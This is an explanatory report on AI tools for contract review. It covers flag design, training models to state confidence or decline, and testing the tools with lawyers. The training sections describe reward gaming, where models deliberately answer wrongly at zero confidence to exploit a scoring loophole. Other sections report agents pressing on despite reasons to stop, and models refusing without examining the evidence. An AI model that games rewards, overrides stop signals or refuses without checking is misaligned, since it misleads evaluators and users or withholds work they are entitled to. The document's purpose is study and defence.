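Another approach is to make people think before they can accept the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three such designs in 2021, on decisions about food. One made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, one made them wait for it, and one made them ask for it. The designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing a suggestion and an explanation straight away. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

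A delay alone does not ensure that lawyers review the contract carefully, because they can spend the time reading email. In the basic version of the non-disclosure experiment, legal staff had to wait at least half a minute before they could open the model's answer, and they still caught only 28% of its errors.

Having lawyers decide before they see the tool's answer is harder to evade, but it uses up most of the time the tool was meant to save. The staff in that experiment took an average of 212 seconds per statement. At that pace, a report with 50 findings would take almost three hours. Three findings would take about 11 minutes, which is reasonable for a liability cap, an indemnity and a termination right. For clause 12, the tool could show the clause and the question "Which period does the cap cover?" before its own answer. A lawyer who has written "last contract year?" will notice that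 the tool's answer is different.

Clarifying questions can make people think less carefully about the advice that follows. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, half the participants answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant gave its advice. They then spent 55 seconds reading the advice and accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 81 seconds and 39% for participants who had answered no questions. They also accepted more of the correct answers, so the questions had made them less critical in general.

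The effect was strongest for mistakes on subjects that the questions had covered. People accepted 60% of answers with a mistake on one of those subjects and 43% of answers with a mistake elsewhere. In one scenario, the assistant asked whether the person wanted to install a smart lock without help, then recommended one that fit that preference but would arrive after the deadline. People seem to have assumed that the rest of the answer was right because it respected their preference.

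A contract tool still has to prompt the lawyer for some information, such as which side the client is on or a missing Schedule 3. But once lawyers have supplied it, they may check the findings that depend on it less carefully than they should. The tool could show what each answer changed, for example "Schedule 3 contains no separate cap, so clause 12 applies to data breaches", and quote the relevant words from the schedule and the clause. Nobody has tested whether this makes lawyers check more carefully.

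People who answered the questions were also more satisfied with the assistant, although they let more mistakes through. Buçinca and colleagues similarly found that their most effective designs got poor ratings. Together, these results are a good reason not to choose a contract tool by asking the pilot group which one they liked.

### What a missing flag seems to mean

Flags change how people read the unmarked text. Several of the students who used U-Lens said they read it less carefully, and one said there was "no way" they would check an unmarked sentence. But another, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems the system had missed.

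Good flags can lose their benefit if lawyers stop checking unflagged findings. Suppose a report contains five errors, and a lawyer who sees no flags would catch two of them. The tool then flags three of the five. The lawyer catches 60% of those, or 1.8 on average, but stops checking the unflagged findings and misses the other two errors. An average of 3.2 errors reach the client, compared with 3 without flags, even though the flags worked as intended.

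In a parallel study, Nielsen and colleagues found that highlights did not change the share of time law students spent on each part of a complaint. This gives some reason to hope that highlighting doubtful text won't lead lawyers to neglect the rest. But the highlights in the study marked influential words rather than doubtful ones, so students had no reason to take unmarked text as approved.

Many products try to address this with a general disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes. Check important information." Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which disclaimers about a model's limits reduced excessive trust. But a disclaimer applies equally to all 50 findings, so it can't help the lawyer tell the doubtful finding on clause 12 from a correct one on governing law. It may help the vendor in a dispute more than it helps the lawyer.

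A better notice would give the measured error rate, for example "Lawyers checked 200 unflagged findings last quarter and found six errors". This doesn't tell the lawyer which findings are wrong, but it shows that unflagged findings can be wrong and roughly how often. The tool should also avoid putting a green tick on any finding that nobody has checked. A label such as "No flag" or "Not checked by a lawyer" is more accurate.

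### A confidence dashboard for lawyers

A February 2026 article in Cybersecurity Law & Strategy proposes a confidence dashboard. The article compares language models to a junior associate who delivers every memo with the same confidence, whether she has spent three hours on a citation or half remembers it. A supervising lawyer wouldn't know which parts of her work to check. The article argues that AI companies misunderstand lawyers' needs when they spend billions on small reductions in hallucination.

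The diagnosis is right, but the criticism of reducing errors is less convincing, because lawyers don't have to catch errors the tool never makes.

A dashboard's usefulness depends on what it displays. One confidence figure for the whole contract would be nearly useless, because an average of 92% could include a liability cap at 55%. A percentage beside each finding would be better for sorting, but the single percentage that Villavicencio and colleagues tested did not improve decisions. Coloured low, medium and high labels would resemble those that led students in the U-Lens trial to waste about a third of their checks. All three displays also need scores that separate right findings from wrong ones, and many models can't yet provide such scores for contracts.

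A more promising version would be a to-do list. It would rank the flags by what is at stake, list each missing document once, and show the measured error rate for everything else. The confidence scores would help set the order, and the lawyer could open them if needed.

### Rewriting the flag on clause 12

Suppose the supply agreement is still unsigned, the planned payments are the same as before and the tool has doubts about the cap. Many tools would produce something like this:

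> This clause may be open to interpretation. Please review carefully.

The warning would fit almost any clause in any contract. At best it makes the lawyer suspect that something is wrong, and suspicion alone changed very little in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. The first rewrite names the words and the problem:

> Clause 12: "the preceding year" could mean more than one period.

Now the lawyer knows what the tool is questioning, which is what the U-Lens participant wanted from a label. The flag marks one phrase because of its meaning, and doesn't shade every word that the model found improbable. It also avoids "most likely", which people treated much like "I am sure". But the lawyer still has to work out the possible periods and whether the difference matters, so the second rewrite does that:

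> Clause 12 caps the supplier's liability at "the fees paid in the preceding year". This could mean the 12 months before the claim, the last calendar year or the last full contract year. For a claim on 1 October 2026, the cap would be £300,000 on the first reading and £100,000 on the other two.

Of the 18 U-Lens participants, 17 said the explanations helped them see what was at issue in a passage. The flag itself includes the quotation because so few people found the mistake that required opening a source. The flag also presents the three readings as equals, since plainly stating the tool's preferred reading would encourage the lawyer to accept it.

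None of these experiments tested a sum of money in a warning. The argument for including one is that a lawyer with ten flags and an hour left has to choose, and £200,000 is easier to compare with other problems than "medium risk". The third rewrite puts the sum first and adds what to read and what to do:

> The liability cap in clause 12 could be £100,000 or £300,000. The clause limits liability to "the fees paid in the preceding year". For a claim on 1 October 2026, the cap is £300,000 if this means the 12 months before the claim, or £100,000 if it means the last calendar year or the last full contract year. Read clause 12 and check whether clause 1 defines "year". Next, get Schedule 3, which is missing and may set a separate cap for data breaches. Then ask the supplier to define the period, for example as "the 12 months ending on the day the customer notifies the claim".

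The "Read" line sends the lawyer to the contract because people who were given the model's own diagram of its reasoning opened fewer links. A suggested next step probably won't replace the lawyer's judgement. The students using U-Lens took the system's first recommendation in only 43 of 90 checks, and ten of the 18 said the guidance helped them work out what to ask or look for.

The note should not get much longer. Eight of the 18 complained that U-Lens gave them too much to read, and one of them most wanted to know why the system had marked a passage as doubtful. The payment dates underlying the two sums can go behind a link.

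Even the last version could mislead, because a lawyer who trusts its list of three readings may not think of a fourth, such as the 12 months before the breach. Ending the note with a question, such as "What else could the supplier's lawyer argue?", might help. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which questions that made people reason about an AI's answer helped them spot flawed claims. A question would add a few seconds to each flag, so the tool should include one only for clauses where another reading would be expensive.

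## Training a model to report doubt and to decline

A tool can usefully flag clause 12 only if its model reports doubt about it, and standard training discourages such reports. Developers can address this by changing what they reward, but a badly chosen reward can teach a model to hedge everything or even to answer wrongly on purpose.

### Why models guess

Most training and testing gives a model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while declining scores 0, so guessing always gives a higher average score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

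*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of that paper, compares two OpenAI models on a set of factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower, so a developer choosing by accuracy would pick o4-mini.

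The paper's remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. If a model should answer only when its confidence is above some threshold *t*, the score is:

> right answer: 1
> abstention: 0
> wrong answer: −*t* / (1 − *t*)

At *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a model's confidence is 85%, its expected score from answering is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5, so it should decline. At 95% confidence, the expected score is +0.5, and at 90% it is zero.

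A firm can calculate the penalty from its own costs. In the earlier example, declining cost less than giving a flagged answer once the chance of error passed 20%, which corresponds to *t* = 0.8 and a penalty of 4.

Kalai and colleagues also suggest stating the scoring rule in the question, so that a model can guess when that is harmless and decline otherwise. They tested this on 4,326 questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

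### Rewarding honest confidence

The threshold score teaches a model whether to answer. To sort findings for a lawyer, the tool also needs a number, and that calls for a proper scoring rule, which means a score that is best on average when the model states its true chance of being right. The squared-error rule behind the Brier score is one. If *q* is the stated confidence and the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is −(*q* − outcome)². For an answer whose true chance of being right is *p*, the average reward is:

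> −*p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*² = −(*q* − *p*)² − *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term doesn't depend on *q*, and the term before it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Suppose a finding has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 70% yields −0.21 on average, compared with about −0.27 for stating 95% and −0.25 for stating 50%.

Used alone, this reward has a bad loophole. A model can give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and collect the highest possible reward, which is zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close the loophole by adding a point for being right:

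> reward = outcome − (*q* − outcome)²

An honest model's expected score is now *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which is *p*². That is above zero whenever the model has any chance of being right, so a deliberate mistake never improves the expected score, and the answer most likely to be right always has the highest one.

If a developer doubles the weight on squared error, an honest model's expected reward is 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5. On any question where the model is less than 50% sure, it would then score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence.

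Reinforcement learning with this reward works as follows:

1. The model receives a question with its source text, and writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score.
2. It repeats this several times for the same question.
3. Software compares each answer with the answer key and calculates the reward.
4. The training algorithm makes responses that beat the average for that question more likely, and the others less likely.
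5. The process continues over thousands of questions.

Suppose the question is whether the supply agreement restricts assignment. Clause 23 does, without using the word. Four responses might earn these rewards:

| Response | Confidence | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, under clause 23 | 90% | 0.99 |
| Yes, under clause 23 | 60% | 0.84 |
| No such clause | 60% | −0.36 |
| No such clause | 95% | −0.90 |

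The average is about 0.14. Training therefore reinforces both right answers and discourages both wrong ones, the overconfident one most.

Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using questions that require facts from two paragraphs. Ordinary training, which rewarded only right answers, gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. The combined reward gave 62.1% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the combined reward gave a calibration error of 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any training. Because calibration error was much higher on these other sets, a model trained this way on general questions would still need checking on contracts.

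Their data resembles the Schedule 3 problem because they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. But the answer key still contained the original answers, so the model could earn points by guessing what was in the missing paragraphs, provided it stated low confidence. A contract model trained that way would learn to guess the contents of Schedule 3 from the usual market terms instead of asking for the schedule.

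### The July 2026 comparison of rewards

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, trained three small models with up to 13 different rewards to see whether the loopholes matter in practice. They do. These are the accuracy figures for Qwen 2.5 3B on a similar set of questions with paragraphs removed:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
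|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Squared error only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Right answers plus squared error | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers plus double squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With squared error alone, the model stopped answering correctly altogether. With the double weight, it stopped answering correctly mainly on the harder questions, as expected from the algebra. Some of its final responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The logarithmic score did even more damage, probably because it favors deliberate mistakes on more questions. It favors them whenever the model is less than about 65% sure, compared with 50% for the double weight.

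A developer could easily miss this loophole. When the same questions were asked with no paragraphs removed, the last two rewards in the table gave almost the same accuracy as rewarding only right answers. The loophole appeared when the questions got harder, so a reward that works on standard agreements could fail on heavily negotiated ones.

Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that punish overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. The models' confidence mostly shifted in the direction each reward favored. Underconfidence is usually the less harmful mistake in contract review, but the reward that favored it most strongly cut accuracy on easy problems in one mathematics set from 53% to 33%. A reward for correct answers combined with an ordinary squared-error penalty on confidence is the safer starting point.

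The comparison doesn't settle whether a model should say "not enough information" with 100% confidence or speculate with confidence near zero when the source text lacks the answer. For contracts, the first is much better, because a lawyer can act on a fact like "Schedule 3 is missing". The answer key should count that response as right.

### Teaching by example

A simpler method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model to imitate examples of good responses to questions, including justified refusals. This needs no reward function, but the model may learn surface features of the examples instead of the reason for declining.

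Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, shows how badly training a model to decline can fail. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 2,276 trivia questions. Each prompt stated a confidence threshold, and the example response was an answer or a refusal depending on the model's estimated chance of being right. At a threshold of 75%, which was not in the training examples, the fine-tuned model answered 1% of questions. When Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words", the model answered at least 93%.

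Training on four thresholds instead of two made the model's decisions more orderly, but the same line in the instructions still undid them. A contract tool's instructions change often, for example to shorten reports, so this is a realistic way to lose a safeguard without noticing. The same training gave better results on Qwen2.5-7B, and the study covers only short factual questions, so it doesn't show that teaching by example always fails.

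Reinforcement learning can also reward a model for declining to answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and invented answers.

### Stating the rule in the prompt

Most firms can't retrain the model inside a product they buy, but they can often change its instructions. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a prompt with three parts. It asks the model for a confidence score, gives a scoring rule of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know", and adds five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. Under that rule, the model does better by answering only when it is more than 70% confident.

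To find out whether the model declined the right questions, the researchers made it give a best guess after every refusal. These are the results for GPT-5 mini on questions about obscure facts:

| Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Errors withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53% | 5% | 99% |
| Told to say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 88% | 47% |
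| I-CALM prompt | 56% | 36% | 64% | 81% |
| Software cut-off on stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 66% | 82% |

The plain "I don't know" instruction had the lowest error rate, but it also threw away more than half of the right answers. With the same instruction, Llama 3 8B answered 0.2% of the questions. I-CALM was far more selective, but for GPT-5 mini it did slightly worse than having software reject answers below a confidence cut-off. It did better than the cut-off for the other two models, slightly for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and by a larger margin for Llama.

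Without a request for a confidence score, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of the questions and was worse at choosing which ones to decline.

The payoffs clearly changed the model's behaviour, but not in the way their values implied. In a version without the principles, Zong and colleagues raised the announced penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100. To maximise its expected score, the model should then have answered only when it was more than 99.4% confident, but the share of its answers that were wrong stayed at about 42%.

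### Whether open models follow a stated threshold

Moon tested this more directly in November 2026, on 12 versions of four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt stated a threshold, and some also told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain". At a threshold of 75%, that instruction raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With the instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point, and in the wrong direction.

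The models were bad at deciding when to abstain as well as at estimating their own chances. In another test, Moon told them the probability that a given answer was right and asked whether to give it or abstain, and their choices still barely depended on the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better when Moon supplied the probability, but the threshold hardly affected how often they declined when they had to answer questions themselves.

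The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested declined more often as the threshold rose, so the result may not hold for the strongest models. But a tool that declines more often after its prompt changes does not necessarily apply the firm's threshold. The buyer should ask the vendor to show how often the tool declines at two or three thresholds, with everything else unchanged.

Having the tool's software apply the threshold is safer. Moon also tried this, releasing an answer only if a recalibrated score exceeded the threshold. The share of questions answered was 46% at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. A similar filter on OLMo 3, tested at 75%, did worse than declining everything when 100 labelled examples were used to set the scale, but slightly better with 200. A filter calibrated on one set of questions could also fail on another, so a firm should calibrate on its own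 labelled findings, as it would for any recalibration.

### Training a separate selector

The software can get the score it compares with the threshold from a second model trained to recognise wrong answers. Terven and colleagues tested such a checker in the October 2026 study described earlier, where it worked on trivia but not on a second set of questions. They also trained the answering model itself to decline, so the two methods can be roughly compared.

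The study used twelve reinforcement learning runs on Qwen3-14B, covering four versions of the method. The best version answered 27.6% of the trivia questions and got 22.1% of those wrong. The separate checker released answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those were wrong. The twelve reinforcement learning runs took about 24 hours, while training the three checkers took under two. Differences between the four versions could have been due to chance, and the budgets were not matched, so the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning can't work.

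Part of the trouble may be that the algorithm rewards each response relative to the others for the same question. If the model answers every time, a higher penalty for answering lowers every score by the same amount, so the comparison cancels it out. The model learns directly from the penalty only when some of its responses decline and others don't. Showing it some examples of refusals first might therefore help.

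The checker has another advantage for a firm that buys its model, because the firm can train a checker without access to the model's internals. A vendor that controls the model can reasonably combine the two approaches by training the model to state its confidence honestly and leaving the decision to software.

### What reasoning training does

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models are worse at noticing that something is missing, though they ought to be better. It uses more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright, because of missing details, false premises or unknown answers. Some are mathematics or science problems with the background deleted, leaving only the final question.

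Two models with extra reasoning training declined 24% less often, on average, than the models they were built from. They often invented missing background and gave a definite answer even when their written reasoning contained doubts. Allowing more reasoning generally made this worse. One likely cause is that reasoning training mostly uses problems with a single checkable answer, so it includes few cases where the right response is to decline.

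Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones can still notice a reason to decline and go ahead anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that frontier models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions that lacked necessary information. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of when AI agents should hold back from acting, GPT-5.5 came across the reason to stop and went ahead anyway in 28% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 17.5%. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which used instructions for robots, more reasoning also made the GPT-5.4 models decline less.

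Some of the newest models err the other way, by declining too often. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with an option to abstain. When the right answer was on the list, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, the Claude models abstained 36% to 49% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra 63%. When a wrong answer replaced the right one, abstention rose by only 5 points on average. It is reasonable for a model to decline a question it can't answer even if the right option is listed, so the 63% may be partly justified. The small rise is more worrying, because it means that whether the models abstained hardly depended on whether the right answer was there.

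A developer in late 2026 therefore can't assume that a new model needs training to be more cautious. Some models need training to answer more often, and nearly all need to get better at distinguishing when to answer from when to be cautious.

### The data a contract model needs

None of these training studies used contracts. Most used short questions with one right answer, and a contract model also has to learn what to do when competent lawyers disagree or a document is absent. Its training examples might look like this:

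| What the model sees | Response that earns the reward |
|---|---|
| A cap at "the fees paid in the preceding year" | Gives the rival readings and flags the clause |
| The same cap with "the preceding calendar year" | Answers without a flag |
| A reference to Schedule 3, which is absent | Asks for Schedule 3 and declines the data breach question |
| Schedule 3 attached, with nothing on liability | Answers that clause 12 applies |
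| No assignment clause anywhere | Reports that there is none |

Several lawyers should interpret each of the ambiguous clauses, and their readings should be recorded separately. Suppose two of three lawyers read "the preceding year" as the 12 months before the claim and the third reads it as the last contract year. If the answer key keeps only the majority view, it rewards the model for stating that view with 100% confidence. If the key picks one of the three readings at random each time, it rewards 67% confidence, which is accurate but doesn't show that the doubt comes from disagreement among lawyers. A better key would treat "lawyers read this in two ways" as the right answer and penalize any reading that none of the lawyers would accept, because otherwise the model will learn to list every reading it can construct.

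Three readings of 300 clauses would take about 53 hours at the pace of the legal staff in the non-disclosure experiment. The developer should reserve some of the clauses for testing.

Examples with a missing clause take much less work to make, since software can delete a clause from an existing contract, but careless deletion leaves clues. If deleting the assignment clause makes the numbering jump from 22 to 24, the model will learn to look for gaps in the numbering, and a contract that never had the clause won't have a gap. The developer should renumber the clauses and correct the contents page and cross-references. When a schedule is removed, the reference to it in the main agreement should stay, because it shows that something is missing. Damani and colleagues kept the total number of paragraphs constant when they removed some, which prevents a model from using length as a clue.

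Pairs of nearly identical examples teach the model which words matter. In the table, the word "calendar" settles which year the cap refers to. Without such pairs, a model could earn most of the reward by flagging every liability cap. Both halves of a pair should go into the same set, either training or test, so that the test doesn't partly measure the model's memory of the other half.

The clear clauses matter as much as the doubtful ones. They should include wording that sounds vague but that the lawyers all read the same way, since a model can easily mistake style for ambiguity. The ratio of clear to doubtful clauses should also be close to that in real contracts. If half of the training clauses deserve a flag, the model will probably flag far too many in an agreement where only three or four do.

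### How training goes wrong

Blanket hedging is the most obvious failure. The model learns to flag or decline everywhere because it is rarely penalized for doing so. Its flag rate is then nearly the same on clear clauses as on doubtful ones. A developer can confirm the problem as Zong and colleagues did, by forcing an answer after each refusal and counting how many would have been right. The remedy is to add clear clauses to the training data and reward a plain right answer more than a hedged one. If the model still declines too much, the developer can lower the reward for declining.

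A model can also decline to answer without examining the evidence. *EarthRecord* (2026) gave AI agents questions about changes in land use that they could answer by examining satellite images. On one group of questions, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 39% of runs, typically after two steps, and in 95% of those runs it hadn't opened an image. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in 4% of runs on the same questions, typically after 12 steps. When the evidence was insufficient, Astra abstained in all 36 runs and Opus in 35. A buyer who tested the models only on unanswerable questions would have seen almost no difference between them.

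A contract tool with this problem would answer "I could not determine this" after opening only two pages of an 80-page agreement, and its log will show which pages it opened. To prevent this, the developer can reward a refusal only if it names the documents searched and what is missing, and software confirms both. The model should lose points for declining a question that the contract answers.

A model's confidence may follow the wording of the request instead of the evidence, as it did when Moon asked for shorter replies. Developers can test for this by asking each question in several equivalent ways and checking whether the model's confidence or refusal rate changes. They should also vary the instructions in the training data, and check how the model words its confidence as well as the scores it gives. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, found that models often use decisive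 language for claims that they contradict when asked again, and that training to calibrate confidence to accuracy can make this mismatch worse. This is another reason to let software choose the wording of the flag.

Rewarding a model for flags that lawyers rate highly may also teach it to write thoughtful-sounding flags about points that were never in doubt, and to leave out the awkward ones. None of these studies trained a model on such ratings, but Moon found a related effect from preference training, which rewards whichever of two responses people or a model prefer. Across all four model families, the models were more overconfident after this training, by 9 percentage points on average, while their accuracy hardly changed. Rescaling the models' probabilities afterwards removed most of the increase in overconfidence.

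The warning sign is that lawyers' approval scores rise while the flags get no better at finding errors and disputed clauses in a labelled set. To avoid this, the developer should reward flags based on what lawyers found when they read the contract without seeing the flags. Lawyers' ratings can still help with length and tone once the model has flagged the right clause.

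## Testing the tool and the lawyer together

Flags can make a contract review worse if lawyers stop checking unflagged findings. A firm can't find out whether this will happen by testing the tool alone, because it depends on how lawyers respond to the flags. Williams calls the aim appropriate reliance, which means accepting the tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A firm can measure this by recording how often reviewers accept correct findings and how often they reject incorrect ones.

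Testing the tool by itself is still the place to start, because it is cheaper than a joint test and reveals real errors that can be shown to lawyers afterwards.

### Planting problems in contracts

The test set should start from finished contracts of the kind the tool will review. Before anyone changes them, a lawyer should read each one and record the defects it already has. Otherwise a tool that finds a real defect will lose marks for a false alarm. The firm then plants problems, and for each one keeps a clear control, which is the same contract without the problem:

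| Planted problem | Change to the supply agreement | Right response | Clear control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Replace a precise period in clause 12 with "the preceding year" | Flag the clause and give the rival readings | The precise period stays |
| Removed clause | Delete clause 23 on assignment and renumber the rest | Report that there is no such clause | Clause 23 stays |
| Missing document | Take out Schedule 3 but keep the reference to it | Ask for Schedule 3 | Schedule 3 is attached |
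| Contradiction | Set the cap at £300,000 in clause 12 and £500,000 in clause 19 | Quote both clauses and flag the conflict | Both clauses say £300,000 |

Conflicting numbers are easy to find, but a tool can detect some contradictions only by working out the order of events. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (2025) describes a 21-page agreement for the sale of a company in which five contradictions were planted. In one of these, payment could fall due before the seller received the statements.

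Some test contracts should also combine problems, such as an ambiguous definition that causes a contradiction ten pages later. Roy Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that their CLAUSE benchmark doesn't test such combinations. In its yes-or-no task, they gave the models both the original contract and the altered one. A lawyer reviewing a supplier's draft has no clean original, so a firm's test should supply only the altered version.

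Counting only the planted problems that a tool finds will favour tools that flag everything. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. But Litvak did not measure false positives, so the scores can't show which systems would have given an editor too many needless comments. All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, which is a good reason to include many removed clauses among the planted problems in a contract test.

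*To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker for published research for both missed errors and false alarms. The researchers inserted 90 mistakes into 15 papers to see how many the checker missed. They also reviewed all 316 issues it flagged in 60 unaltered papers to see how many were real. A firm can run both tests on its own contracts.

The test also needs many controls. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (Tekin, 2026) found that an older model returned text for 45.4% of the questions that had no matching clause. Only nine of CUAD's 41 clause types had at least 30 test contracts with the clause and 30 without it. Two types had no contracts without the clause, so nobody could calculate how often the model invented those clauses. Thirty controls are a bare minimum, because a tool that makes no mistakes on 30 could still have an error rate of nearly 10%.

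Lawyers will disagree about some of the answers. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a litigation review in which junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that an expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents that the juniors had accepted. Two lawyers should therefore confirm each planted error separately, and the firm should move any they dispute to the ambiguous set. "It's ambiguous" should count as a right answer for that set, as it does in a set of 138 insurance questions that Chen and colleagues used.

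### Three figures to report

Suppose the tool makes 1,000 findings on the test contracts and 50 of them are wrong. It flags 100 findings, including 35 of the wrong ones. The report on the tool should give:

- missed errors: 15 of the 50 wrong findings have no flag, so the flags cover 70% of the errors
- needless flags: 65 of the 950 correct findings have a flag, or 6.8%
- accuracy among unflagged findings: 885 of 900 are right, or 98.3%.

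If the tool had flagged only 25 of the wrong findings, 97.2% of the unflagged findings would have been correct. A buyer would hardly notice the difference in a sales presentation, but it can determine whether the flags are useful.

These figures cover only what the tool reported. If the tool didn't flag that Schedule 3 was missing, there is no finding to mark wrong, so the firm has to count unreported problems separately.

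### Testing lawyers with and without flags

The test should use errors and flags that the tool actually produced. Each lawyer should review some contracts with flags and others without, assigned at random. If lawyers choose for themselves, enthusiasts may use flags more often, or people may save them for the hardest contracts, and the comparison will be unreliable. Some lawyers should review each contract with flags and others without, so that differences in difficulty between contracts don't bias the results.

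Working with flags for an hour may change how a lawyer reads the next report, so half the lawyers should start with flags and half without. The reports without flags should say that flagging is switched off, because a lawyer who doesn't know this could take the absence of flags to mean that nothing is wrong.

The test's time limit should come from the firm's own records. If lawyers usually spend two hours on a report with 50 findings, the test should give them two hours and let them leave findings unchecked, as they do at work.

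The test should also use a realistic error rate, because people look less carefully for things they rarely find. In a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists first saw ten cases in which the AI's suggestion was always right, then 40 cases in which 12 suggestions were wrong. Even very experienced readers were accurate in only 45.5% of cases when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. The opening run of correct answers is worth copying, but 12 errors in 40 is far more than a good contract tool makes. At one error in 20, a lawyer has to review 240 findings, or about five contracts, to encounter 12 errors. That is expensive, but a shorter test would be a poor measure of complacency.

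The test should measure the advice the lawyer would send. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors but revised only 21% of their own ratings on those items, compared with 17% where the AI was right. If a lawyer marks a wrong finding as doubtful but still copies it into the advice, the test should count the error as missed.

### Separating over-reliance from shared error

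A first judgment, recorded before the lawyer sees the tool's finding, separates over-reliance from a misreading that the lawyer and the tool happen to share:

| First judgment | Tool's finding | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The lawyer resisted a wrong finding |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Shared error |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The tool helped |
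| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when a person's first judgment already matches the tool's answer. An older scoring method still counts these cases as over-reliance when both are wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 recorded a first judgment. Twenty of the 22 used lay participants, so there is little evidence from experts.

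Suppose 100 lawyers read clause 23, then see the tool's incorrect finding that the clause allows assignment without consent. Seventy read the clause correctly at first, but 14 of them switch to the wrong answer after seeing the finding. Three of the other 30 correct themselves. That leaves 41 lawyers with the wrong answer, but over-reliance explains only 14 of them, so a firm that blamed the tool for all 41 would overstate the problem almost threefold.

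Asking lawyers for a first judgment makes them think harder than they would at work, so the results will probably make the tool look safer than it is. One remedy is to add a group that reads the clauses without any tool. If 30% of that group misread clause 23 and 41% of the lawyers with the tool do, the tool's wrong finding raised the error rate by a net 11 percentage points. This comparison can't identify which lawyers the tool misled, but it doesn't change how they work. It is also the only practical method for findings such as "there is no assignment clause", where a first judgment would require reading the whole contract.

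It also helps to know why lawyers misjudge when to rely on the tool. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of loss. One comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and the other comes from failing to tell its good advice from its bad. Lawyers who accept nearly everything may only need to know the tool's true error rate. Lawyers who override findings often, but override the wrong ones, need better evidence beside each finding.

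### When flags do more harm than good

The catch rates in this example are invented, and a firm should replace them with its own. The tool again makes 1,000 findings, of which 50 are wrong. Without flags, lawyers catch 60% of the errors and miss 20. With flags, they catch 90% of the flagged errors but only 20% of the unflagged ones, because they have stopped looking there:

| Share of errors flagged | Flagged errors missed | Unflagged errors missed | Total missed |
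|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | – | 20 | 20 |
| 70% | 3.5 | 12 | 15.5 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 20 | 22.5 |

With 70% coverage, the flags prevent four or five misses. With 50% coverage, the lawyers would have done better without flags, even though they caught nearly every flagged error.

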